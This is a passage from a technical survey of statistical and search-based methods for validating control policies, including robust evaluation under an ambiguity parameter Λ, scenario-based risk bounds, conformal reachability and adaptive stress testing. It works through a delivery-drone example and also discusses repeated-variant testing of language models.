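where v is the value of the next state. A wrong threshold can therefore only make the tail look worse. In the example with three next states, the true tail mean is 0.2, while a threshold of 0.8 gives −0.1 and a threshold of 0.1 gives 0.1. Bennett and colleagues prove that if the value function is right, the bound stays valid in large samples even if the threshold and the visit ratio are wrong. It also stays valid if the value function is wrong but exactly solves the recursion for the wrong threshold. A badly trained value function that does neither has no such protection, and neither does a tester who chose too small a Λ.

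Bennett and colleagues first tested the estimator on an artificial control problem in which smaller states are always better. The worst-case model is therefore easy to work out, and they could simulate the true worst-case value. They drew 20,000 transitions in each of ten repetitions and compared their estimator with one that used only the value function and one that used only the visit ratio. Their estimator had the smallest mean squared error at every Λ they tried (1, 2, 4 and 8). Its advantage over the value function alone was large at Λ = 1 but only 9% to 20% at higher values. The estimator's typical error rose from about 0.002 at Λ = 1 to 0.09 at Λ = 4, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the worst case was much harder to estimate than ordinary performance.

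The second test used a sepsis simulator trained on hospital records. The policy scored 0 for a death, 1 for a discharge and 0.5 while treatment continued, and its value was the average of these scores over time, with a discount factor of 0.95.

| Λ | Value function only | Full estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.546 ± 0.003 | 0.532 ± 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.454 ± 0.040 | 0.515 ± 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.381 ± 0.077 | 0.338 ± 0.086 |

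At Λ = 1, the full estimator matched the true value of 0.532. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the policy is fairly insensitive to shifts within Λ = 2, but that the worst case at Λ = 4 implies very high mortality. The evidence for the first conclusion is weak, because the drop from 0.532 to 0.515 is smaller than the spread between runs, and the simpler estimator's value fell by 0.09. All the runs used the same 20,000 transitions, so the spread does not include sampling error. Bennett and colleagues leave open whether shifts as large as Λ = 4 are realistic.

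### Letting only named parts of the world shift

Using the same Λ for every transition allows changes that an expert may know are impossible. In *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021) ask the expert to draw a causal graph and mark the variables whose behaviour may differ in deployment. The adversary can then change only how those variables evolve, within a divergence-based limit. The other variables still depend on them as they do in the logged data.

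They evaluated a treatment policy in another sepsis simulator, with a reward of +1 for discharge and −1 for death. The policy came from a population in which 20% of patients had diabetes, and the expected shift was in how patients' glucose levels fluctuate. The ordinary estimate of the policy's value was −0.037. The worst case was −0.939 when every part of the state could shift and −0.662 when only glucose could. In both cases, no probability could rise by more than a quarter in one step, but death was still nearly certain in the first case because small shifts can build up quickly.

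The narrower set gives a less pessimistic number, but Singh and colleagues did not compare it with the policy's value in a shifted version of this simulator. If heart rate also behaves differently in the new hospital, the −0.662 bound may not hold. The method also assumes that the records contain every common cause, so it would not detect the pilots' use of rotor noise. The method suits a tester who trusts the records but expects a specific change in deployment.

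### Learning from one long record

Li and colleagues address sampling error when the tester has one long run of correlated steps under an unknown policy. Their ambiguity set limits the average divergence between the estimated and candidate transition rows, weighted by how often each state-action pair appears in the record. The adversary can therefore move the rows for rare pairs far from their estimates while adding little to the average. The divergence is the Burg entropy from the earlier table of shapes, so the set can include models with outcomes that are absent from the record.

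The estimator is the policy's worst long-run average reward over this set. If the set has radius ρ and the record has T steps, the probability that the estimator overstates the policy's true reward shrinks roughly as e^(−ρT). Li and colleagues prove that no other estimator in a broad class achieves that rate while giving a higher guarantee.

In their experiment, an agent moves around a grid of 25 cells. The recorded policy chose "up" about 90% of the time and "right" less than once in 1,000 steps, while the new policy chose all four directions equally often. An importance-sampling method would give each "right" a weight of about 278. With records of 500 to 2,000 steps, the new estimator's guaranteed rewards were higher than those of two competing methods when all three overstated the new policy's reward equally often. However, each frequency of overstatement came from only 20 simulated records.

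The formal guarantee requires far more data. The theorem's finite-sample version includes a penalty of (SA)² log(T + 1)/T, where SA is the number of state-action pairs and T is the number of logged steps. With 100 pairs and ρ = 0.01, the largest radius in the experiment, T must exceed about 17 million before the theorem gives any guarantee. The set also links the rows through one shared budget, which makes finding the exact worst case NP-hard in general. Unlike Λ, ρ can shrink as the record grows, because it covers only sampling error, not hidden causes or a changed environment.

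### What samples cannot certify

The crash bounds in earlier sections assume that every trip eventually ends. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) ask whether a tester can certify such an assumption for a fixed policy from samples alone. They let the tester collect new runs of the policy, which provide more information than logs do.

Their certificate assigns each state a non-negative number that falls on average by at least some fixed amount at every step until the process reaches its target. Since the number cannot fall below zero, the process reaches the target with probability 1. For the drone, the expected number of remaining steps can serve as this number. It is 1.19 from Cruise and 2.07 from Degraded, and it falls by an average of exactly 1 per step.

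Akshay and colleagues prove that no method can produce such a certificate, or check a proposed one, at a chosen confidence level if the number of samples may depend only on that level and the size of the problem. Suppose a hovering drone lands at each step with an unknown probability ε. A certificate exists for every positive ε but not for ε = 0, and the two cases look identical until the drone lands. Seeing a landing with 95% probability takes about 3,000 steps if ε is one in a thousand and about 3 million if it is one in a million, so no fixed number of steps is enough for every positive ε.

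This result concerns a claim about unlimited time, but samples can still support claims about a fixed number of steps. If 300 independent trips all end within 50 steps, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 99% of trips do.

Certification becomes possible again if every non-zero transition probability has a known lower limit, p_min. The tester estimates a model and computes the expected time to the target from each state. These times are a valid certificate for the real process if the model's total error is less than 1/B, where B is the longest expected time from any state. Guaranteeing this can take an enormous number of samples. If p_min is 0.01 and some state is five steps from the target, the theorem requires a total error below one part in a trillion. Akshay and colleagues do not know whether exponentially many samples are necessary. The certificate was valid in all seven of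 their test models, although the error condition held in only four.

An engineer cannot get p_min from samples either, but might derive it from the design of the landing system, for example from a guaranteed success rate for each attempt.

### Choosing Λ

Λ cannot be determined from logs, because different values can fit the same records. In a hypothetical second world, all damage is alike, flying on from Degraded always carries a 10% crash risk, and pilots toss a coin to decide whether to fly on or slow down. If damage in the first world takes a fresh value at each visit, and slowing down is equally risky on average in both worlds, the two produce identical records, but the right Λ is 1.8 in the first and 1 in the second. *Flexible sensitivity analysis for observational studies without observable implications* (2018) makes the general point that data do not identify such parameters, so their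 size must come from prior knowledge and expertise.

To choose Λ, researchers often leave out a recorded variable, treat it as hidden, and measure how much difference it makes. Suppose the drone's log records wind, and the crash probability from Degraded is 8% in calm air, 14% in gusts and 10% overall. Wind then multiplies the overall crash probability by up to 1.4. A tester who believes that no hidden factor matters more than wind could set Λ to 1.4, which would be too low for the rotor noise. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) warns that such benchmarks don't limit the effect of the real hidden factor without a strong assumption that it resembles the recorded ones. *Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) proposes defining the parameter from the start as a multiple of the measured effect, so that analysts have to state which variables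 they are comparing.

In this comparison, the tester should also avoid treating an estimate of how strongly hidden factors influence decisions, such as Γ, as an estimate of Λ. The pilots were nine times as likely to fly on with light damage as with severe damage, but this changed the next-state probabilities by a factor of only 1.8.

Randomised data can show that a proposed Λ is too small. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) combines randomised trials with ordinary medical records to estimate a lower bound on the strength of hidden confounding. For the drone, the operator could flip a coin to decide whether to fly on from Degraded. If 36 of 200 flights that continued ended in a crash, the true crash rate would be at least about 13.5% with 95% confidence, compared with 10% in the log, so Λ would have to be at least 1.35. The operator would lose 36 drones in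 this trial, and the result would not show that 1.35 is large enough for deployment.

The tester can also report the policy's margin, the largest Λ at which it still meets its limit. For the drone, this is about 1.71 in both states. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends trusting an evaluation if the range of possible values is narrow and collecting more data if it is wide. However, a narrow range is reassuring only if Λ is large enough. Engineers and pilots would have to judge whether anything missing from the log, or different in deployment, could make a crash 1.71 times as likely as the records suggest.

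## Testing on a sample of environments

Choosing Λ means judging how far the world could differ from the records. A tester who can sample whole environments at random, such as delivery districts, can avoid that judgement with the scenario approach. The tester runs the policy in each sampled environment and bounds the violation risk, which is the chance that a new environment falls short of the guaranteed performance. The tester also doesn't have to decide which errors can occur together, because each district has its own combination of conditions.

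### The worst of N environments

Suppose the tester draws N districts independently and somehow learns the drone's exact crash probability in each. The worst figure, say 4.6%, becomes the guarantee. To bound the risk that a new district is worse, imagine ranking all possible districts from worst to best and marking off the worst share, ε. If at least one of the N draws falls in that share, at most a share ε of all districts can be worse than the guarantee. The bound fails only if all N draws miss the worst share, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^N. Setting this equal to the allowed error η gives

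ε = 1 − η^(1/N).

For 300 sampled districts and η = 0.01, ε is 1.5%, so the tester can be 99% confident that no more than 1.5% of districts are worse than the worst of the 300. The same formula works for a limit fixed in advance if every sampled district meets that limit.

| Violation risk, with 99% confidence | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 90 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | about 4,600 |
| 0.01% | about 46,000 |

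Cutting the risk tenfold takes ten times as many environments, but raising the confidence from 99% to 99.99% only doubles the number.

On average, the risk is lower than the 1.5% bound. A new district is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 301, so its chance of being the worst is 1/301, or 0.33%. The bound is higher because it has to hold for 99% of the samples a tester might draw.

The formula does not depend on the number of states or the shape of the distribution. The 2026 survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* calls this kind of guarantee distribution-free, but warns that the violation risk may be unacceptable in safety-critical uses. The guarantee covers most environments but does not limit how badly the policy does in the rest, so a drone that always crashes in 1% of districts could still pass.

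### When performance is only an estimate

In practice, the tester observes flights rather than exact crash probabilities. Schnitzer and colleagues account for the sampling of both environments and flights in *Certifiably Robust Policies*, which also supplied the earlier interval formulas.

The first step is to split the sampled environments into a training set and a verification set. Training favours policies that do well in the training environments, so the worst result there would make the policy look better than it is. Unlike the confidence regions described earlier, the scenario bound holds only for a policy chosen independently of the data used to test it. A tester who receives a finished policy from another company can use every new environment for verification.

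In each verification environment, Schnitzer and colleagues record the policy's flights and use them to learn an interval MDP that contains the true transition model with probability at least 1 − γ. They then use robust evaluation to compute a lower bound on the policy's success probability in that environment.

The lowest of these lower bounds becomes the guarantee. With γ = 0.0001 and 300 environments, the chance that all 300 bounds are right is only about 97%, which is too low for a 99% guarantee. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore allow a few bounds to be wrong, without knowing which, and raise the violation risk to compensate. The resulting guarantee covers both the choice of environments and the flights within them.

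Their experiments used 600 environments, split equally, and up to a million simulated trajectories in each. The six benchmarks ranged from 7 to 80,980 states. In the drone benchmark, 15 parameters control how likely the drone is to drift off course in different parts of the map. The policy's guaranteed success probability of 0.71, mentioned earlier, came with a violation risk of at most 2.7% at 99% confidence. The policy's success probability fell below 0.71 in 0.3% of 1,000 fresh environments. This is close to the 0.33% expected when the guarantee is set by the worst of 300 environments, so most of the gap between 0.3% and 2.7% comes from requiring high confidence.

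If the policy succeeds at least 71% of the time in at least 97.3% of environments, its average success probability over all flights is at least 69%.

The risk bound depends only on the number of environments and the chosen confidence levels, so it was 0.027 for both the seven-state benchmark and the 4,096-state drone model. For the largest benchmark, a model of the Firewire communication protocol, Schnitzer and colleagues used 150 verification environments, and the bound was 0.055.

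A low violation risk is of little use if the guaranteed performance is also low. In a benchmark where a vehicle must stay in contact with its controller, two training methods produced policies with the same risk bound of 0.027, but one policy had a guaranteed success probability of 0.7767 and the other had 0.0002.

### Dropping the worst environments

One freak storm in the sample can pull the guarantee down a long way. The tester may drop the k worst environments and use the next worst as the guarantee, in return for a higher risk bound. With exact performance figures, the bound fails only if k or fewer of the N draws fall in the worst share ε, so ε solves

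Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i) = η, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i environments from N. For k = 0 this is the earlier formula. Schnitzer and colleagues extend it to estimated performance. The table gives both versions for 300 environments and 99% confidence, along with how often the drone fell below each guarantee in the fresh environments.

| Environments dropped | Risk bound, exact performance | Risk bound, estimated performance | Observed in fresh environments |
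|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 6.6% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The tester should choose k before seeing the results. Someone who computes all three guarantees and reports the most attractive has three chances of being wrong, so the confidence may fall from 99% to 97%. The tester should also explain the dropped environments. Five bad districts in 300 suggest that about one future district in sixty will be similar, and the operator may be able to recognise and avoid those districts.

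### Guarantees from runs alone

Learning an interval MDP requires a finite list of states and knowledge of which transitions are possible. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) removes both requirements by estimating performance in each environment directly from complete runs of the policy. It then combines the estimates into a guarantee for a new environment. The number of runs needed does not grow with the number of state variables, so the method also suits continuous systems. The paper's worked example uses 250 environments, with 1,000 runs in each, at 99% confidence.

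If runs can go on forever, the method requires a measure that cannot get worse after recording stops. For a delivery drone, "delivered the parcel" is such a measure because a delivery cannot be undone. A drone that is still flying may crash later, so "has not crashed" does not qualify unless the tester counts every unfinished trip as a failure.

The number of runs per environment still affects whether a policy passes. Suppose the tester simulates 1,000 trips in each district and wants 99.99% confidence in each district's result. A district with 21 crashes has an upper limit of about 4.3% on its crash rate, which meets the drone's 5% requirement. A district with 30 crashes fails because its upper limit is about 5.5%, even though its estimated crash rate is only 3%. With 10,000 trips and the same 3% rate, the limit falls to 3.7%. A safe policy can therefore fail if the tester simulates too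 few trips per district, and the violation risk stays high if the tester samples too few districts.

A simpler design treats each run as a separate draw. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) draw a starting state uniformly from a chosen region, together with a random sequence of disturbances. They set both the allowed violation probability and the allowed error to 1%. By the earlier formula, 459 runs without a violation would support the claim that the violation probability is at most 1%. That claim concerns the share of runs, not the share of environments. A drone that always crashes in one district in a hundred and never elsewhere has an overall crash probability of 1% if it flies equally often in each district.

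Curcio and colleagues make this test part of training. If a run breaks a safety constraint or earns too little reward, they add it to the training set, retrain the policy and test again on fresh runs. Once a policy passes, they enlarge the region of starting states and repeat the process. Retesting until a policy passes raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. If 20 unsafe policies each have a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 18%, so the tester should divide the allowed error among the attempts.

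The verified regions were 6.14 times as large as mathematically certified ones for a cartpole, a cart that balances a pole, and 224.04 times as large for a quadrotor drone. A cartpole has four state variables and a quadrotor has twelve, so if these factors measure volume, both verified regions were on average about 1.57 times as wide in each direction. The larger regions support a weaker claim, because the mathematical certificate covers every starting state in its region, provided that its simplified model is right.

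Policies from standard reinforcement learning failed the same test, with violation rates of about 2.6% to 54%, although their training had converged. Both new policies completed the course on a real quadrotor in the wind of a powerful fan, while the mathematically certified controller failed. The simulated disturbances did not include a fan, so the 1% bound does not cover this result, which is separate evidence of robustness.

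### Margins around predicted paths

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) combines sampled runs with a learned model of the system, which predicts the path the policy will take from a given starting state. A technique called conformal prediction uses the model's errors on 1,000 calibration trajectories to set a margin around each predicted path, sized to contain the whole real path at least 90% of the time. A starting state passes if the predicted path, including its margin, avoids every unsafe state.

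They then checked 2,000 further trajectories. If a share v of N trajectories passes, their theorem puts the probability of staying safe at no less than

(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) (1 − α)(1 − δ).

The term under the root accounts for the limited number of trajectories. α is the chance that the real path leaves the margin, and δ is the allowed sampling error. With N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the result cannot exceed 83%, even if every trajectory passes, so a test with these settings could never show that a drone meets a 5% limit. With α = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, about 6,100 trajectories would be enough if all of them passed.

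Ma and colleagues tested seven control settings. In cartpole, their policy kept a high safety guarantee for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), while no competing method had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps (one second). Two competing methods also had long guarantees for quadrotors, but only because their drones had learned to stay roughly in place.

The theorem assumes that the margin is reliable from every starting state. Conformal prediction normally guarantees this only on average, so the margin could be too narrow for the most dangerous starting states. Simply counting the runs that break a constraint needs no such assumption and can give a stronger result. If none of the 1,000 calibration runs did so, the tester could be 95% confident that the violation probability over the same number of steps is at most 0.3%. The margins are more useful during training, where Ma and colleagues use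 a smooth approximation of them to push the policy away from unsafe states.

### Mapping where a policy fails

A bound on the violation risk does not show which conditions cause the violations. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (Chi, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) fits a polynomial that predicts performance from an environment's parameters, such as packet loss in a network. The polynomial is then used to find the parameter regions where the system may break a requirement. The paper applies this method to systems under worst-case decisions, but the same sampling theorem covers the performance of a fixed policy.

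Such a map takes many more environments than a single bound. For a polynomial with m coefficients, the theorem requires

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + m + 1).

A quadratic in the drone benchmark's 15 parameters has 136 coefficients. The tester would need about 28,300 environments to be 99% confident that large prediction errors occur in at most 1% of environments, compared with 459 for the single worst value. Chi and colleagues also found that polynomials fitted exactly as the theorem prescribes could follow the sample too closely and predict new environments badly. In their experiments they used a smoother fit, which the theorem does not cover, and checked it on independent samples.

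### The same distribution in testing and deployment

All these guarantees assume that deployment environments come from the same distribution as the test environments. The tester doesn't need to know that distribution, only to sample from it, but this is easy to get wrong in a simulator. Chi and colleagues drew their parameters uniformly and say that this was not a measured deployment distribution. An engineer who samples wind speeds uniformly between 0 and 15 metres per second gets a bound for conditions in which all those speeds are equally common.

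The effect of some mismatches between test and deployment environments can be bounded. If no kind of environment is more than twice as common in deployment as in the test, the violation risk can at most double, from 2.7% to 5.4% for the drone benchmark. If 10% of deployment environments are of a kind the test could never have drawn, such as districts with freezing fog, the policy might fail in all of them. The bound then rises to about 12.4%, even if the other 90% match the test perfectly. Conditions that change after deployment also break the assumption that test and deployment environments come from the same distribution.

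The draws also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 environments are ten districts on each of 30 days, and the day's weather determines how well the drone does. The tester then has only 30 independent draws, and the risk bound with exact performance rises from 1.5% to 14%.

Quadrotor experiments show that a verified policy can fail outside the conditions it was verified for. Curcio and colleagues took two policies verified only for the initial, smaller region and flew them through a course in a more detailed simulator. Neither policy finished. The course may have taken the drones outside the verified region, the simulators' physics may have differed, or both. The 1% bound covered neither possibility. The policies verified on the enlarged region completed the course.

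### Varying the tasks of a language model

Nobody can write down a transition model for a language model's users, because the next state may be anything a person types. A tester can still sample tasks, vary them slightly and repeat them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) does this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

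Single-try accuracy does not show how a model's errors are spread. Suppose one model always fails on 3% of families and never on the others, while another has a 3% chance of failing on any question. Both score 97% on single tries. If they must answer all four variants in a family correctly, the first succeeds on 97% of families and the second on only 89%. The second model can answer every question, but it cannot be relied on for any particular family.

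Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best scored 96% to 98% on single tries and succeeded at least once in every family, but they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, when the score required consistent success across repeats and variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

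Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries and a failure would look absurd to a person. This makes the test good at exposing unreliability, but its families are not a random sample of what users ask, so the remaining 14% does not estimate how often these models are unreliable in everyday use.

A company that wanted a bound on violation risk could draw requests at random from its own users and write a family of variants for each. If a model answered every variant correctly in 90 families, the company could be 99% confident that the model would make an error in at most 5% of new families under the same test. The result would apply only to that version of the model. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes significant progress on the exam within six months, but an update that fixes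 old errors can also introduce new ones.

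## Turning the worst-case model into test runs

A random sample of environments may contain none of the rare conditions under which a good policy fails. Robust evaluation helps the tester find these conditions more directly, because it produces a worst-case model as well as a bound. With a total variation radius of 0.02 in each state, the drone's worst-case model has a crash probability of 4.43% and differs from the nominal model in two rows.

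### From altered rows to a test plan

The tester first ranks the changes by how much each adds to the crash probability of a trip. To calculate that amount, the tester multiplies the expected number of visits to the state in the worst-case model by the probability moved and by the difference in nominal crash probability between the old and new next states.

| Altered row | Probability moved | Visits per trip | Difference in crash probability | Added to a trip's crash probability |
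|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 0.02 from Delivered to Crashed | 1.086 | 1 | 2.17 points |
| Degraded | 0.02 from Cruise to Crashed | 0.098 | 0.979 | 0.19 points |

The two amounts add up to the whole rise from 2.07% to 4.43%. The tester starts with sudden crashes from normal flight, which account for the larger amount.

The next step is to run the policy in a simulator altered to match the worst-case model. The quickest way to alter it is to override outcomes. Whenever the simulated drone is about to deliver its parcel, the program crashes it instead with probability 0.02/0.90, or 2.2%. Applying the same override when a degraded drone is about to return to Cruise reproduces the 4.43%, but this only checks the arithmetic.

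Changing the simulated physics is more informative. Engineers look for a possible cause, such as gusts between tall buildings, and strengthen it until 3% of visits to Cruise end in an immediate crash. The gusts affect the policy's sensor readings, so it may slow down or overcorrect, which a fixed table cannot show. A thousand trips are enough for a first comparison, since the nominal model predicts about 21 crashes and the worst-case model about 44. If the count is far above 44, the gusts probably have other effects too, such as damaging more drones.

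Experts then judge whether the altered behaviour is physically possible. This matters most when the policy has failed, as the drone's policy would if its limit were 4% instead of 5%. The records contain 69 crashes in 6,850 visits to Cruise, and a true crash probability of 3% would have produced about 206. If deployment conditions match those in the records, the engineers can reject the altered row and tighten the set. Using the interval limits for Cruise and keeping the old radius for Degraded lowers the bound to about 2.8%.

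The engineers may instead find a credible cause that the records do not cover, such as a new route through gusty streets. They then keep the altered row in the set and repair the policy, perhaps by making it fly further from buildings. The repaired policy needs a new robust evaluation, because a different model may now be the worst. Ideally, experts judge each row before they know whether rejecting it would turn a failure into a pass.

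### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST) keeps a single probability model and searches for the most likely way to fail within it. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the environment's disturbances, such as gusts or other pilots' manoeuvres, as the actions of an adversary. Reinforcement learning trains the adversary to solve

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …, provided that the path ends in a failure,

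where xₜ is the disturbance at step t and sₜ is the state of the simulator.

The adversary receives a reward of log p(xₜ | sₜ) at every step before the end. If the run ends in a failure, the adversary also receives a fixed bonus. Otherwise, its reward is reduced by the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failing. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the paths that fail, the most likely one receives the highest total reward. The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failure.

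In the drone's nominal model, the most likely failure is a direct crash from Cruise, with probability 1%. Degrading and then crashing has probability 0.09 × 0.10, or 0.9%. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, note that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other. That bound applies to each path separately. The drone's crash paths have a combined probability of 2.07%, about twice that of the most likely one.

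Lee and colleagues applied AST to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulated pilots always obeyed instructions, after five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones. The adversary controlled how they flew when they were not following an instruction. The prototype was compiled software with a hidden internal state, so the search chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of disturbances directly. Reusing a failure's seeds could replay it exactly.

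AST found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found none in the same computing time. The starting positions came from a distribution chosen to make near collisions likely, so the 18% is not a failure rate.

In several two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude before a pilot responded, so an instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the other. In some three-aircraft cases, conflicting messages between pairs of aircraft led the system to give all three the same climb rate, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this rare problem and were working on it.

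Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed and the older system, TCAS, did not. Out of 2,700 starting configurations, 10 led to such failures. When they searched for encounters in which only TCAS failed, 22 did. This kind of comparison can help a tester decide whether an update has introduced new weaknesses.

### Unavoidable and repeated failures

The most likely failure may be one that no policy could have prevented. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found this problem in a simulation of two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk. In all 25 failures that AST returned, a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped.

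They tried two changes to the reward. One adds a bonus for failures whose trajectories differ from those already found. With this bonus, the 25 failures included 4 in which a car braked too little for a pedestrian and 6 in which the second car came too close to the first. Pedestrians still caused the other 15.

The second change counts a collision as a failure only if the car broke a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for more than a chosen share of the run. In a test with one car and one pedestrian, the car drove improperly for over a quarter of the time steps in most of the collisions found this way. Under the original reward, the car was usually not at fault. The change directs the search towards faults that engineers can fix, but it also discards collisions in which the car followed the rules, even if a more cautious car might have avoided them. Corso and colleagues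 tested the two changes separately and left combining them to future work.

Ships raise a similar problem, because an adversary that controls other vessels can simply ram the one being tested. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) reward the other ships for approaching an interception but discourage abrupt changes of course. The trained adversary remained effective when the researchers replaced the collision-avoidance system with another version.

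In the first use of AST on a commercial truck's driving software, Warner, Eddy and colleagues also found repeated failures (*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The adversary added errors to the truck's estimate of a nearby vehicle's position. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. After 1,000 training runs, AST caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, but the collisions tended to follow a single pattern.

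Warner and colleagues also trained a diffusion model, a type of generative model, on the runs that came closest to a collision. It produced only nine collisions in 300 runs, but they were more varied than those AST found and needed much more likely sensor errors. AST had therefore not found the most likely failures, although that is its objective. In four of the nine collisions, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. The other five were failures of the driving software.

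### What each method takes on trust

AST's results depend on the probabilities in its model. The drone's two most likely crash paths, at 1.0% and 0.9%, swap ranks if the true probability of crashing from Degraded is above 11.1% instead of the estimated 10%. An outcome with zero probability in the model can never appear in a path. For example, if the records for a returning drone contain no crashes and the model's probabilities match those records, AST will not find a crash on the way home.

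A model that gives an event too high a probability can also mislead the search. In some of the encounters that Lee and colleagues found, a pilot suddenly accelerated towards another aircraft just before passing it. They judged such cases even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots receive earlier traffic alerts that the simulator omitted.

Robust evaluation doesn't need exact probabilities, but it depends on the limits of the ambiguity set. It treats a barely credible model inside the set the same as a likely one, and it ignores every model outside. Suppose the drone's true probability of entering Degraded is 0.18. A set with a radius of 0.02 around the estimate of 0.09 excludes this value, so the 4.43% bound no longer applies. AST could still return the path through Degraded, because it can find any path with positive probability. The tester would then learn about the danger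 but underestimate how often it occurs.

AST can also run in a detailed simulator, where a failure may depend on timing that a table of states leaves out, as with the altitude crossings during the pilots' response delay. A tester can combine the two methods by running AST with the worst-case model's probabilities. Warner and colleagues did something similar when they set the sensor errors to the largest their safety specification allowed instead of measuring a real sensor. They expect a truck whose sensors meet the specification to be at least as safe as in their tests.

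### Rare failures in learned agents

Earlier work on learned agents showed that random testing can easily miss failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that it takes at least 1/ε random runs to be confident that a failure rate is below ε. A car that may fail at most once in 100 million miles would therefore need at least 100 million miles of test driving.

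One method trains a neural network to predict which starting conditions will cause a failure. A good agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learns from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often during training. The tester draws many starting conditions, runs the final agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

| Agent | Random runs to find a failure (median) | Guided runs (median) | Reduction in runs (median) | Speed-up in time, including training the predictor |
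|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times | 27 times |
| Simulated humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times | 61 times |

A tester would have needed more than 300,000 random runs, more than in the agent's entire training, to have a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fall even once.

The predictor can also help estimate how often an agent fails. Uesato and colleagues ran risky starting conditions more often than they normally occur and corrected for this with importance weights. They needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000 to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability.

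The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. A simpler strategy, replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, found no failures in one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle all of those conditions. The predictor can generalise beyond those cases, but it would help little if training had replaced the old weaknesses with entirely different ones.

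The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (MIT Press, 2026), by Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues, brings these techniques together and is available as a free PDF. According to Penguin Random House, it covers falsification, failure probability estimation, reachability analysis, explainability and runtime monitoring. Reachability analysis is the closest to robust evaluation because it computes every state a system could enter, for example under bounded noise. JuliaCon's *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025) demonstrates several of the book's methods on an aircraft collision-avoidance problem.

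### How much a search result proves

A search that finds no failure is weaker evidence of safety than a computed bound, because the bound covers every path in every model of the set. In the 82 two-aircraft encounters where AST found no near collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, tested a learned controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. They let an adversary change the brightness of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adaptive stress testing found a way to steer the aircraft off the taxiway with changes of 0.028, but not with changes of 0.027. The controller's margin is therefore below 0.028, and it could also be below 0.027 because the search can miss failures.

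Another of their results shows that the search did not always find the most likely failure path. When the adversary could only brighten or darken pixels by up to 0.035, AST found a failure path with a log-likelihood of −148. Also allowing four milder disturbances could not make that path less likely, but the search then returned a path with a log-likelihood of −250.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, say that confidence in a system grows with the number of samples that reveal no failure. If the runs are independent and random, the tester can use the number of failure-free runs to calculate an upper bound on the crash probability. Runs from a guided search don't support such a bound unless the tester corrects for how the search chose them, as Uesato and colleagues did.

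A failure found in simulation, however, is stronger evidence against a policy than a loose bound. The drone's earlier bound of 5.13% exceeded the 5% limit only because the damage grid was too coarse. But if engineers simulate gusts they consider realistic and 130 of 2,000 trips end in a crash, the crash probability in those gusts is at least 5.6% with 95% confidence, and the drone fails the limit whatever the radius or grid. A single crash path from AST would not show this, because the requirement allows some crashes.

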